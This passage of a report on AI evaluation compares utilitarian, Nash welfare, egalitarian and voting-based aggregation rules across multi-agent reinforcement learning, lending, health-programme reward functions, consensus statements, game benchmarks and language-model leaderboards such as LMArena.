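For some score tables, theory can show in advance whether two rules will lead to the same choice. For the rest, someone has to apply both rules and compare the results. Researchers have done this with training recipes, reward functions, lending decisions, written statements and the outcomes of simple games. The choice changed sharply in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

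### Nearly the same harvest, divided differently

The clearest change appeared among simulated agents that had to share work. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used reinforcement learning to train groups of agents in three games.

- In Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing, so somebody has to clean while others eat.
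- In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that regrow only if enough remain nearby. Each agent can also fire a beam that costs its target 50 points.
- In Escape Room, five agents can leave through a door for 10 points each, but only while at least three of them pull a lever, which costs each puller a point.

The researchers were selecting training recipes, not finished agents, and they compared ten types of learner. A plain learner optimizes only its own reward. Each of the other nine combines one of three attitudes to the other agents with one of three ways of using their rewards in training. The attitude can be benevolent (the agent gains when the others do), balanced (it weighs its own outcome against theirs in a fixed ratio) or inequality-averse (being ahead or behind counts against it). The agent either has access to the others' true rewards or estimates them from its own experience,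 and the estimates can change either its reward or the size of each policy update.

For each type, the researchers tried different settings on three random seeds and ranked them by average performance minus its standard deviation. They measured performance once by the group's total return (the utilitarian rule) and once by Nash welfare. Their version of Nash welfare adds 1 to each agent's return (6 in Escape Room, where whoever pulls the lever loses points), takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. They then retrained the selected settings from scratch on eight new seeds. The stakeholders here are the agents, and each agent's score is its return averaged over many episodes, so agents that take turns at an unpleasant job count as equally treated.

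Across all the learners in Clean Up, total return selected a balanced type that had access to true rewards, while Nash welfare selected an inequality-averse type that added estimates to its reward.

| Selected by | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The Nash choice gathered 96% as many apples as the utilitarian choice, which achieved only 24% as much Nash welfare as the Nash choice. The 4% gap in apples may not be real, because the 95% interval is 1,405 ± 316. Someone who cared only about the harvest would have had little reason to object to the Nash rule, and the poorest agent would have had strong reason to want it. With three and seven agents, too, the type with the highest total saw true rewards, while the type with the highest Nash welfare estimated them.

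Within a single type of learner, the rule mattered much less. Both rules picked the same setting in 22 of the 30 comparisons (ten types in three games). In the other eight, the setting picked for its Nash welfare had the higher Nash welfare on the new seeds six times, but the setting picked for its total had the higher total only four times. For the balanced type with true rewards in Clean Up, the Nash choice gathered more apples on the new seeds than the utilitarian choice (1,710 against 1,405) and had slightly lower Nash welfare (61 against 65). The intervals overlap widely, so the two settings may be equally good by both rules. Three seeds were often too few to tell which setting was better, and some of the apparent disagreement between the rules is probably due to noise in the estimates.

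Mohamed and colleagues also report each group's lowest return, so we can add the egalitarian rule. The next table applies all three rules to the ten types. It uses the settings selected for total return and their average results on the new seeds.

| Game | Utilitarian winner | Nash winner | Egalitarian winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Benevolent, true rewards (total 1,530) | Inequality-averse, estimates in reward (270) | Same as Nash (lowest 252) |
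| Commons Harvest | Balanced, true rewards (total 744) | Benevolent, estimates in update (36) | Plain learner (lowest 28) |
| Escape Room | Three types tie (total 17) | The same three tie (7.0) | Three other types tie (lowest 0) |

The utilitarian winner in Clean Up differs from the type that the researchers' procedure selected. Their procedure used the three tuning seeds and this table uses the new ones, so the difference comes from the same noise between seeds.

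Escape Room gives the strangest result. In the three groups with the highest total, two agents leave with 10 points each and three lose a point each. The egalitarian rule instead selects groups that never open the door, because their lowest return is 0 rather than −1. This choice lowers the total by 17 points and spares three agents a loss of one point each.

An egalitarian could reasonably attribute this to the pool of candidates. The researchers also trained agents that keep a record of who has gained in past episodes and discount the gains of whoever is ahead. An inequality-averse group with this record earned 13.1 points in total, and its poorest agent gained 1.3 per episode. If we add this group to the pool, it wins under both the Nash and egalitarian rules, while the utilitarian choice stays the same. With seven agents, a strong version of the same mechanism had the highest Nash welfare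 and reached 72% of the maximum total. A weaker version earned more in total but left its poorest agent with a loss.

### Equality at the cost of output

In Commons Harvest, the Nash rule selected settings in which the agents became equal by producing less, which Mohamed and colleagues call the metric's failure mode. For the inequality-averse type with estimates in its reward, agents under the setting selected by total return gathered 271 apples, but the poorest agent got almost none. Under the Nash rule's setting, they gathered 209 and the poorest got 27. This is about what the plain learner achieves, which eats its apples far too early for the orchard to recover.

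The rule still succeeded by its own standard, since Nash welfare doubled from 15 to 30. Most people would probably accept a loss of 62 apples across seven agents if it meant that nobody went without. But the rule failed if the purpose was to find agents that cooperate. A more practical objection is that the researchers' control, whose agents ignored one another and only rescaled their own rewards, beat both settings on all three measures. It gathered 302 apples, had a Nash welfare of 42 and left its poorest agent with 31. A developer who compared only settings of one type would have missed it.

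In lending, a rule based only on equality has a similar drawback. *First-See-Then-Design* compares lending policies on German credit data. Each policy sets a cut-off on the predicted chance of repayment, either one for everybody or a separate one for each social group. One of the paper's two notions of fairness ranks policies by how the worst-off group fares, as the egalitarian rule does. The other measures only the differences between groups, and a policy meets it fully when there are none. The paper calls this second notion egalitarian, but it is different from the maximin rule that this report calls egalitarian.

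With separate cut-offs, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum expected profit under the worst-off-group notion. Removing all differences between groups reduced profit to below 75% of the maximum. Like the Gini coefficient used alone, a measure of differences improves when a better-off group is made worse off, even though this doesn't raise the lowest score. The two notions therefore lead to different policies, although both are meant to protect disadvantaged borrowers.

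The outcome also depended on which policies were available. A single cut-off for everyone couldn't get close to equality without a substantial loss to the lender. Policies that granted some loans at random achieved more equality for the same profit than fixed cut-offs did.

### When the scores miss the people the rule is meant to protect

A rule can change the choice without producing the outcome it was designed for. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found this with reward functions written by Google's language model Gemini Pro. In its simulation of the ARMMAN health programme, health workers can phone 210 of 2,100 participants each week. A reward function sets how much each participant's engagement is worth, and a planning algorithm turns it into a policy for whom to call.

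A user asks the system to give priority to two groups, such as older participants and those with low incomes. The language model writes 20 reward functions, and each function gets a separate score for each request. A social choice rule then picks one function, treating the two requests as stakeholders. The researchers tried 12 such pairs of requests on 15 versions of the programme, making 180 cases. These cases used real data on participants' characteristics and their behaviour without calls, but the effects of the calls were simulated. The researchers also repeated the test with wholly synthetic data.

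The main scoring method simulated each calling policy and measured how well it served each request. The researchers judged the final choices by a separate measure, the percentage change in each group's engagement compared with the programme's default policy. The table shows the sum of the two changes and the smaller of the two, averaged over all cases.

| Rule | Programme data: sum | Programme data: smaller change | Synthetic data: sum | Synthetic data: smaller change |
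|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 | 28.9 | −2.3 |
| Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 | 28.3 | −4.1 |
| Egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 | −1.2 |

The Nash rule performed much like the utilitarian one on the programme data. The egalitarian rule often picked very different functions. In one synthetic case that Verma and colleagues plot, the utilitarian choice helped one group far more than the other, while the egalitarian choice helped both about equally. On average, though, the egalitarian rule roughly halved the total gain without making the less-favoured group any better off in the programme data. In the synthetic data, that group did 1.1 points better, about one standard error.

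This is probably because the evaluation and the scores defined the groups differently. The evaluation counted only the lowest income bracket as "low income". The scores used the definition in the reward function that the language model wrote for that request alone, which could include several brackets. If the evaluation counts the two most extreme brackets of each characteristic, the smaller change in the programme data is 0.3% under the egalitarian rule and −1.2% under the utilitarian one. With three brackets, the figures are −2.0% and −4.4%. So the egalitarian rule did protect the less-favoured group, but with that group defined more broadly than in the headline evaluation.

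Changing the scoring method also changed how the rules compared. The researchers tried a method that needs less computation, in which the language model rated each function from 1 to 5 on each request. In the programme data, the egalitarian rule now had almost the same sum as the utilitarian rule (8.2 against 8.7), and its smaller change was much better (−1.6 against −6.5). The Nash rule did worst on both measures, with −0.7 and −9.9. Ties are likely with 20 functions and so few possible ratings, so the way the system breaks ties could explain some of these differences.

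Under the utilitarian rule, replacing these ratings with simulated scores raised the sum from 8.7 to 21.5. No change of rule made as large a difference when the scores were simulated. A developer with limited time might do better to improve the scores than to argue about which rule to use.

Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much inaccurate scores can worsen the choice. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the selected function's p-mean is at least α² times the best possible p-mean.

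1. Multiplying all of a candidate's scores by α multiplies its p-mean by α, and raising any score never lowers the p-mean. So each candidate's estimated p-mean is also between α and 1/α times the true one.
2. In the worst case, the errors make the truly best candidate look worse by a factor of α and make the selected one look better by a factor of 1/α.
3. The selected candidate's true p-mean is therefore at least α² times the best.

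With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. This bound doesn't limit the number of mistaken choices, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal p-means. The proof also requires positive scores. A score measured as a change from the default policy can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive, so the Nash rule could favour a function that harms both groups.

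### Statements for a divided group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that tested for the same kind of benefit and found none. Participants in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. For each group, a 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote 16 statements that the members might accept. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement, a welfare function picked one, and the participants rated it from 1 to 7. The experiment therefore tested the choice of a single response rather than the choice of a model.

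If the rules had worked as intended, the utilitarian choice should have had the highest mean rating, the egalitarian choice the highest minimum, and the Nash choice the highest product. None of them had the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the lowest rating in the group tended to be higher for the utilitarian choice than for the egalitarian one, the opposite of the expected result.

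Bakker and colleagues suggest that the scores were highly correlated, so a statement with a high predicted mean also tended to suit the person who liked it least. In one of their examples, about banning smoking in the home, the utilitarian choice opposed a ban, and the four people rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. The same fine-tuned model, without any selection, wrote a statement supporting a ban where children are present, which they rated 4, 6, 2 and 4. Everyone preferred the first statement, including the person who wanted a complete ban, so every rule would pick it over the second. The questions also weren't always divisive, since in about half of the main test cases nobody in the group dissented on the basic proposal.

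Prediction error could also explain the result. On familiar topics, selecting from 16 statements instead of using a single unselected one raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by only about 13%. Fine-tuning the model had raised them by about 49% compared with prompting it with examples. If the statement with the highest predicted mean was hard to distinguish from an unselected one, two statements that scored well under different rules would be even harder to distinguish. The ratings were also noisy. Participants rated each statement twice, and the researchers found that 31% of those in the evaluation data were too inconsistent to count as reliable.

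The egalitarian rule requires identifying who is worst off, which means comparing the levels of different people's scores. But the reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, and such comparisons show only the differences between scores, not their levels. This is not a problem for the utilitarian rule, which needs only the differences.

For example, suppose two people's true agreement is 3 and 6 with one statement, and 4 and 4 with another. The egalitarian rule should pick the second. If the predictions for the first person are 3 points too high, the predicted scores are 6 and 6 for the first statement and 7 and 4 for the second, so the rule picks the first. Using one reward model for everybody may have kept the levels roughly comparable, but its training included no check on them. Errors of this kind would explain why the egalitarian choice did badly even by its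 own standard. Bakker and colleagues didn't test this, and their own explanation may be enough.

The same experiment did detect the effect of leaving out some people's opinions. For some statements, the model saw only three or four of a group's five opinions, and the participants did not know whose. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, although they rated the quality of the writing about the same. The ratings were therefore sensitive enough to show whose opinions the model had used, but not which welfare function had combined them.

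Verma and colleagues found something similar when they kept the original requests but also asked the system to avoid shifting benefits between groups that the user hadn't mentioned. They used the utilitarian rule throughout, and their measure of unintended shifts in the programme data fell from 0.32 to 0.10. The gain for the groups with priority rose slightly, from 13.1% to 15.4%.

### When the options leave little room for disagreement

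The highest agreement between rules was in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple games that turns a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios. Each player has two possible actions, so each scenario has four possible outcomes. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules select the same outcome in 90% of the scenarios. Here the options are the outcomes, and the stakeholders are the two players.

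The rules disagree only in the game of Chicken, in which each side can hold firm or give way. Holding firm is best if the other side gives way, but disastrous if both hold firm. There are 379 such scenarios, so the rules must disagree in roughly 40% of them. Often the utilitarian rule rates two outcomes equally and the other rules prefer one of them. Suppose each side gets 3 if both give way. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other side gets 5, and if neither does, both get −10. The total is 6 whether one side gives way or both do. The egalitarian rule prefers that both do, because the lowest payoff is then 3 instead of 1. The Nash rule does too. Cobben and colleagues measure Nash gains from each player's worst payoff, here −10, so the product of the gains is 13 × 13 = 169 if both give way and 15 × 11 = 165 if only one does.

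Elsewhere, much of the agreement between rules comes from the structure of the games. In the 345 scenarios based on Stag Hunt or No Conflict, the same outcome is best for both players, so any sensible rule would choose it. Battle of the Sexes has two good outcomes, each slightly better for a different player. Their payoffs are mirror images, so any rule that treats the players alike ranks them equally, and all three rules produce a tie.

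The rules don't have to agree in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game used in 490 scenarios. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. All three rules favour mutual cooperation. If we raise the successful betrayer's payoff from 5 to 8, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but one-sided betrayal now has a higher total than mutual cooperation, 8 to 6, so the utilitarian rule selects it. The rules agree in all 490 scenarios because GPT-5.1, the language model that wrote them, never set the betrayer's payoff high enough for this to happen.

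Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, to separate the players' strategic problem from differences in power. This leaves out cases where one side has much more to lose, in which the sum and minimum rules can easily conflict. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the rules would agree about a chatbot that serves most users well and one small group badly.

Some comparisons also contain fewer distinct rules than they seem to. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) applied five compromise rules to lending decisions. For each applicant, the system could grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. The researchers simulated the preferences of the bank, the applicant and a regulator from simple assumptions plus random noise.

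The five rules were maximin, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, compromise programming, Nash bargaining and proportional fairness. Compromise programming picks the action closest to everyone's ideal. Nash bargaining multiplies gains over a benchmark, and proportional fairness adds the logarithms of the rewards. Adding logarithms ranks actions exactly as multiplying the rewards does, so these last two rules are identical if the benchmark is zero. The second case study, on home visits for infants, had only two possible actions, so changing the rule could only switch a family from one to the other.

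The results differed mainly between systems that compromised between stakeholders and systems that didn't. Systems that used only the prediction, or served a single stakeholder, tended to do well on measures such as accuracy but worse on equal treatment of groups. When the researchers made the bank and the applicant more self-interested, the trade-off between performance and fairness became sharper. More training data or a stronger prediction model did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared with the alternatives. Vineis and colleagues judge the rules by their overall profit, accuracy and fairness. These can be similar even if two rules give loans to different people, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the rule changes an applicant's result.

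### Which explanation fits

Having few stakeholders doesn't explain why the rules agree, because the reward functions and the games both had two stakeholders and their results were very different. If two stakeholders' scores were independent random numbers, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would agree about 80% of the time. They agreed more often than that in the games, and probably much less often for the reward functions. In the programme data, the observed gap between the two rules was 10 percentage points. If the rules had picked the same function in 80% of cases, their choices in the other 20% would have had to differ by an average of 50 points to produce that gap.

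The amount of conflict between stakeholders' interests fits the results better. In the health programme, calling one participant means not calling another. In Clean Up, every agent would rather eat while another cleans. By contrast, a well-written statement can please nearly everyone, and in many of the games one outcome is clearly best for both sides. Correlated scores are therefore a plausible reason for the null result with statements, though prediction error may also have contributed.

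The rule also mattered less when the candidates were similar. In the experiment with simulated agents, the 22 agreements out of 30 came from comparing settings of one type of learner. In Clean Up, the types that split into eaters and cleaners mostly did so whichever rule picked the setting. For the benevolent type with true rewards, the Nash choice raised the poorest agent's return only from 0 to about 3 apples. The large improvement came from switching to a different type. By analogy, the rule may matter little among checkpoints from one training run and more among models trained for different purposes.

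Prediction error may have hidden a real difference between the rules in the experiment with statements. In the experiment with simulated agents, it created differences that vanished or reversed on new seeds. A changed winner is therefore weak evidence unless the experiment also shows that the new winner does better by the new rule on fresh data. The Clean Up result clearly meets this condition, with a Nash welfare of 270 against 65 and widely separated intervals.

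### The missing test on language models

None of these experiments had people rate a pool of finished language models and then applied several rules to their ratings. Bakker and colleagues had real people rate what a language model wrote, but the candidates were statements, not models. In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues had people rate whole models, but in their simulated panels they varied whose ratings counted and kept the rule the same. The language-model portfolios of Kim and colleagues address disagreement about weights, not about how to treat the worst-served user.

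Researchers could start with ratings like those in PRISM, but each participant rated only a few of the models, so most individual ratings would be missing. Grouping participants by age or another characteristic would leave fewer gaps. A researcher could then compute the sum, the product and the minimum of the ratings for each model and see whether the winner changes. Repeating the calculation with random subsets of raters would show whether any change was more than noise. This check matters most for the egalitarian rule, because a few unusual ratings in one small group can decide the result.

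## Does the rule change which model tops a leaderboard?

Many people choose a model by taking the top one on a public leaderboard, or by trying the first few. Whoever runs the leaderboard has chosen the aggregation rule for them. Some leaderboards combine results on different tasks, and others combine users' votes.

When researchers apply voting rules to the first kind, they treat each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. This is only an analogy, because a task has no welfare. Nobody is worse off if the winner does badly on a grammar test that no user cares about. Arguments from fairness therefore apply only when the tasks stand for users' needs. In a hospital where nurses need summaries of notes and accountants need help with spreadsheets, a model that can't do one of these jobs fails a group of people. Arguments about measurement apply even when nobody's welfare is at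 stake. For example, accuracy and electricity use have no common unit, which is a good reason to compare rankings instead of adding scores.

### Five tasks as five voters

In a small example, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, rank four systems on five tasks. (These are not the models A to D of the earlier worked table.)

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
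|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3 | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | B | A | A | A |

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | B |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Threshold (last places, fewest wins) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |

A comes first on the most tasks, so plurality picks it. But A comes last on the other three tasks, so each rival beats it by three tasks to two. The *Threshold rule* picks the system with the fewest last places and breaks ties by counting the places just above last. Like the egalitarian rule, it gives the most weight to the worst result, but it uses places, not scores.

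Leaderboards usually rank models by mean score, which could pick any of several winners here because the rankings don't show how far apart the scores are. If neighbouring places are always one point apart, the means follow the Borda order and B wins. If D's lead on task 5 is four points instead of one, D has the highest mean. Every system in the table can therefore come top under some familiar rule.

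### When the new winner is human

Voting rules rarely produced such different winners on real benchmarks. Rofin and colleagues applied eight rules to three public leaderboards that are now outdated. GLUE and SuperGLUE test English comprehension, and VALUE tests comprehension of video with text. The entries were systems of that period, such as T5 and versions of BERT, plus a human baseline, which gives people's scores on the same tasks.

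The table compares the winners with the system that had the highest mean, which was ERNIE on SuperGLUE. Two of the rules have not been defined yet. The *Dowdall rule* gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The *minimax rule* picks the system whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest.

| Rule | GLUE (30 entries) | SuperGLUE (22 entries) |
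|---|---|---|
| Borda | Same as the mean | Same as the mean |
| Copeland | Same as the mean | Human baseline |
| Dowdall | Same as the mean | Human baseline |
| Minimax | Same as the mean | Tie with the human baseline |
| Plurality | Tie with the human baseline | Human baseline |
| Threshold | StructBERT + CLEVER | T5 + UDG |

The researchers counted two rules on GLUE, seven on SuperGLUE and three on VALUE that gave a different result from the mean. The seven include minimax, which produced a tie, and the Condorcet rule, which produced no winner.

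These counts overstate the effect on a buyer, who cannot deploy the human baseline. On SuperGLUE, ERNIE lost no head-to-head comparison, even against the humans, so a buyer using majority voting would have no reason to choose another machine. On VALUE, the three rules that changed the winner all put the human baseline first, although it had scores on only some of the tasks. Without it, every rule chose the same system, which led on nine of the 11 tasks. Only the Threshold rule clearly replaced one machine with another. Plurality might also have done so on SuperGLUE if the researchers had removed the humans, because other entries would then have taken the humans' first places.

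Below the top, the rankings differed more. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The researchers used five voting rules to produce full rankings, and the tau between these and the ranking by mean score was −0.05 to 0.41 on GLUE and −0.5 to 0.24 on SuperGLUE. The values are low partly because some of these rules barely rank the systems that don't win. Plurality can't separate systems that never come first, and it left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries in ties.

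The correlations also look too low. On GLUE, the geometric mean has a correlation of only 0.56 with the ordinary mean, although both put the same seven systems first in the same order and have six of the same systems in the last seven places. A correlation that low would require the two means to order more than half of the pairs that could still differ in opposite ways. That is hard to believe of two kinds of average, so the agreement about winners is more reliable than the correlations.

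### The scale of a task and the number of its votes

When tasks use different scales, a single task can decide which system has the best mean. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) give an example in *What are the best systems?* with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. System A has the lowest total, 16.72, followed by B with 19.61 and C with 20.23. This order depends on one task with scores from 10 to 15. On each of the other five, the systems differ by at most 2 points. Without that one task, the totals put C first, then B, then A. The Borda rule gives this reversed order even when all six tasks are included.

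Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny rule but, because it is slow to compute, approximate it with Borda points. They report that on ten real benchmarks, Borda points led to different conclusions from the mean about which systems were best at the time. They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some tasks. In three settings, the mean put more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order after two, three and five reversals respectively. Borda points, applied first within each task and then across tasks, did so only after ten or 11.

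The simulation puts the mean at a disadvantage because the reversed tasks could have much larger gaps between systems than the genuine ones. If the gaps on genuine tasks are a tenth of the size, two reversed tasks outweigh the other 18. A real benchmark can have a large gap for a good reason, such as when only one system can do the task, and a ranking discards the size of that gap.

Combining rankings also requires deciding how much weight to give each task. Rofin and colleagues found that ten of the 22 entries on SuperGLUE could be the Condorcet winner under some choice of task weights, if ties count in their favour. T5, for example, wins if all the weight goes to two question-answering tests. Weights that extreme are unusual, but a company that needs only question answering might reasonably choose them.

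Grouping the votes differently can also change which model wins. In another test, the researchers compared seven small language models on accuracy, use of computing resources and social bias, with the Borda rule throughout. DeBERTa was the most accurate. When every measurement had one vote, models compressed to use fewer resources did best, because each task came with four measures of resource use. When accuracy had 40% of the weight and the other two criteria had 30% each, DistilBERT won. With the same weights, ALBERT won when the researchers first ranked the models within each criterion. Similarly, a user need measured by four tests gets four votes unless someone corrects for it.

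### Noise can matter more than the rule

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of ranking methods for recent language models. Twenty models made 80 attempts at each question from four mathematics competitions, with 30 questions per competition. The paper applies 72 ranking methods to the same answers. These include voting rules (such as Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and minimax), chess-style ratings, Bradley–Terry models, methods from educational testing that estimate each question's difficulty, and network methods such as PageRank.

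Their reference ranking is mean accuracy over all 80 attempts. The table gives Kendall's tau between this ranking and the others.

| | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | HMMT'25 | BrUMO'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other 71 methods, 80 attempts | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest of the 71, 80 attempts | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Methods with the identical ranking | 20 | 19 | 34 | 26 |
| Best method, one attempt | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

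Twenty models form 190 pairs. A correlation of 0.94 means about six pairs are ordered differently, while 0.78 means about 21. Even under the best method, cutting the attempts from 80 to one therefore changed the ranking more than switching from mean accuracy to a typical alternative with all the data. The rankings that differed most from the mean-accuracy ranking came mostly from versions of minimax, a few other voting rules, and methods that give hard questions more weight.

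These correlations cover the whole ranking, so they don't show how often the top model changed. The methods that produced identical rankings also have the same top model. On AIME'25, the leader solved 80.4% of the questions and the runner-up 72.9%, so few sensible rules would rank another model first.

With one attempt per question, 21 methods, including plain accuracy, tied for the best result on HMMT'25. On the other three tests, the best method added one more answer from each model, produced by always taking the most probable next word. Adding this answer made the rankings steadier on all four tests but less accurate on HMMT'25, the hardest test, where the ranking based on the extra answers differed most from the ranking based on ordinary ones.

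The researchers also repeated the one-attempt analysis on random pools of five, ten and 15 models. The average agreement hardly changed with pool size, but agreement varied far more among small pools than among large ones. On AIME'24, the standard deviation was 0.21 for pools of five and 0.06 for pools of 15, so a buyer with a shortlist of five can't count on the average.

A rule that ranks models consistently can also measure something other than accuracy. With all 120 questions pooled, one version of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates models with low Borda scores, was the best at reproducing its own final ranking from single attempts (0.89). But its agreement with accuracy was only 0.81, while 21 other methods reached 0.87.

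Even when more data removes the noise, different rules can put different models first. Hariri and colleagues prove this with an example of three models and eight questions. Model X alone solves three questions, X and Y both solve another three, and Y and Z both solve the last two. X has the highest accuracy, with six correct answers to Y's five and Z's two, and it beats Y on three questions and loses on two. Yet the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit puts Y first, with a strength of about 4.60 against 4.47 for X and 1 for Z, and would still do so if the eight questions were copied a million times. This happens because the fit ignores questions on which two models do equally well, and Y never loses to Z, while X loses to Z twice.

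The earlier result that Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda order requires every pair to be compared equally often. It doesn't apply here because, once ties are dropped, X and Z have eight comparisons but Y and Z have only three. A version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly on all four competitions, while the ordinary version did so only on HMMT'25.

The high agreement in this study may not extend to groups of users who want different things. A model that is better at math tends to do better on most questions, so the questions, which serve as the "voters", produce similar rankings. On AIME'25, the best model solved four fifths of the questions and the weakest solved under a fifth.

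### One score for users who disagree

On an arena leaderboard, the voters are people. A user of LMArena, the best-known one, types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), as of January 2026 LMArena fitted one Bradley–Terry score per model to everybody's votes, giving more weight to votes on pairs that it rarely showed. It displayed two models as tied when the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped.

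The formula predicts the same chance of a win for every user, so it can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. Two example populations ranking six models, a to f, illustrate this limitation. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten groups of equal size, each with a different ranking. Every group ranks a, b or c first and f fourth.

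In both populations, 60% of users prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and so on for all 15 pairs, so the leaderboard ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f in both cases. Among users who try the top three, 40% of the first population find only the three models they like least, while everyone in the second finds their favourite.

Someone who wants a single winner loses less, because model a is the Condorcet winner and has the most first places in both populations. But rules that depend on the bottom of each person's ranking can go wrong. In the second population, f is the only model that nobody ranks last, so the Threshold rule picks it. In the first, 60% of users rank f last. A developer can't tell from the pairwise totals which population they have, however many votes the site collects.

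### Protecting a shortlist

Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a leaderboard to serve every sizeable group of users. They adapt *local stability*, a condition from the theory of committee elections. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable shortlist for every k.

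In the divided population, the shortlist of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit for a shortlist of three is a third. Replacing c with f fixes this, because the list then includes every user's favourite.

For a shortlist of one, the limit under local stability is 100% of users. No model can exceed it, so every model passes, including one that nearly everybody dislikes. Local stability protects people who will try several models from the list, but it doesn't restrict which single model a company deploys.

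The proposed mechanism builds a shortlist of k models in rounds.

1. It samples users and finds a lottery over lists of about k/2 models that is approximately stable on average over the draw.
2. It keeps one of those lists. A user counts as satisfied if the best model on it is at least as good for them as the best model on about a quarter of the lists that the lottery could have drawn. The mechanism picks the list that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied, and some list always leaves no more than about a quarter.
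3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with a list half as long.
4. It combines the lists from all the rounds.

Apart from sampling error, at most 8/k of all users can be satisfied in the first round and still prefer the same outside model to the whole shortlist. Each later round has a list half as long as the one before, which doubles the limit, but only a quarter as many users, so it adds half as much to the total. The sum 8/k + 4/k + 2/k + ... comes to 16/k.

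This guarantee is weak for shortlists of a realistic length. With k = 10, its upper limit on the share of users who prefer the same outsider is 160%, and the limit falls below 100% only when k exceeds 16. To get a full ranking, the mechanism computes shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and adds the new names from each in turn, which loosens the guarantee by another factor of four. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

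The mechanism also requires more than one vote from each user, and the number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. In a simulated run for a shortlist of five, 18,540 users made a median of 38 comparisons each and a maximum of 98. In a run that ranked 20 models, 39,080 users made a median of 24 and a maximum of 95. A second method adds one model at a time for users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee and used 74,150 users in one run, but they made a median of only five comparisons and a maximum of 45. Both methods choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers, so a site can't simply apply them to votes it already has. They also assume that a user's preference between two models stays the same from one prompt to the next.

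To test the current leaderboard, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulation from LMArena votes released in 2025. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and fitted a separate ranking to each category. Each category became a cluster of simulated users whose rankings varied around the category's. With little variation, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it did so only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never did. Both new methods satisfied local stability every time, and the second did slightly better.

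The published rankings suggest that an early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the failures. It ranked sixth on the leaderboard but first in the two categories with the most weight, which together make up 30% of the simulated users. That share is above the limit for a list of four (25%) or five (20%) but below the limit for a list of three (33%), which matches the pattern of failures.

If this explanation is right, the harm was probably small. The finished version of the same model ranked first on the leaderboard, and a version of ChatGPT ranked second. These were also the second choices of the two categories. Like a majority vote, local stability does not account for how much anyone stands to gain.

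Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in all the sample rankings that the researchers published, under the Bradley–Terry method and both new methods. It would probably also have won under plurality, but narrowly. If each category's votes are proportional to its weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro has about 34% of the first places and its preview version has about 30%.

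## Can the scores support the rule that is applied to them?

The way somebody measured the scores can change the winner even when the rule stays fixed. Suppose the five stakeholders in the four-model table had used a scale from 20 to 30 instead of one from 0 to 10, so that each of them gives every model 20 points more. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. The utilitarian rule still picks A and the egalitarian rule still picks C, but the Nash rule now picks A instead of B, because the products are 12,474,000 for A and 12,223,143 for B. A's lowest score is now 21 rather than 1, so its bad result for stakeholder 5 hardly lowers the product. (Adding 13 points isn't enough to change the choice, but adding 14 is.)

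A developer may also rescale each person's scores on purpose, so that people who use big numbers don't have more influence. One method rescales each person's scores so that their favourite model gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. Another divides each person's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1.

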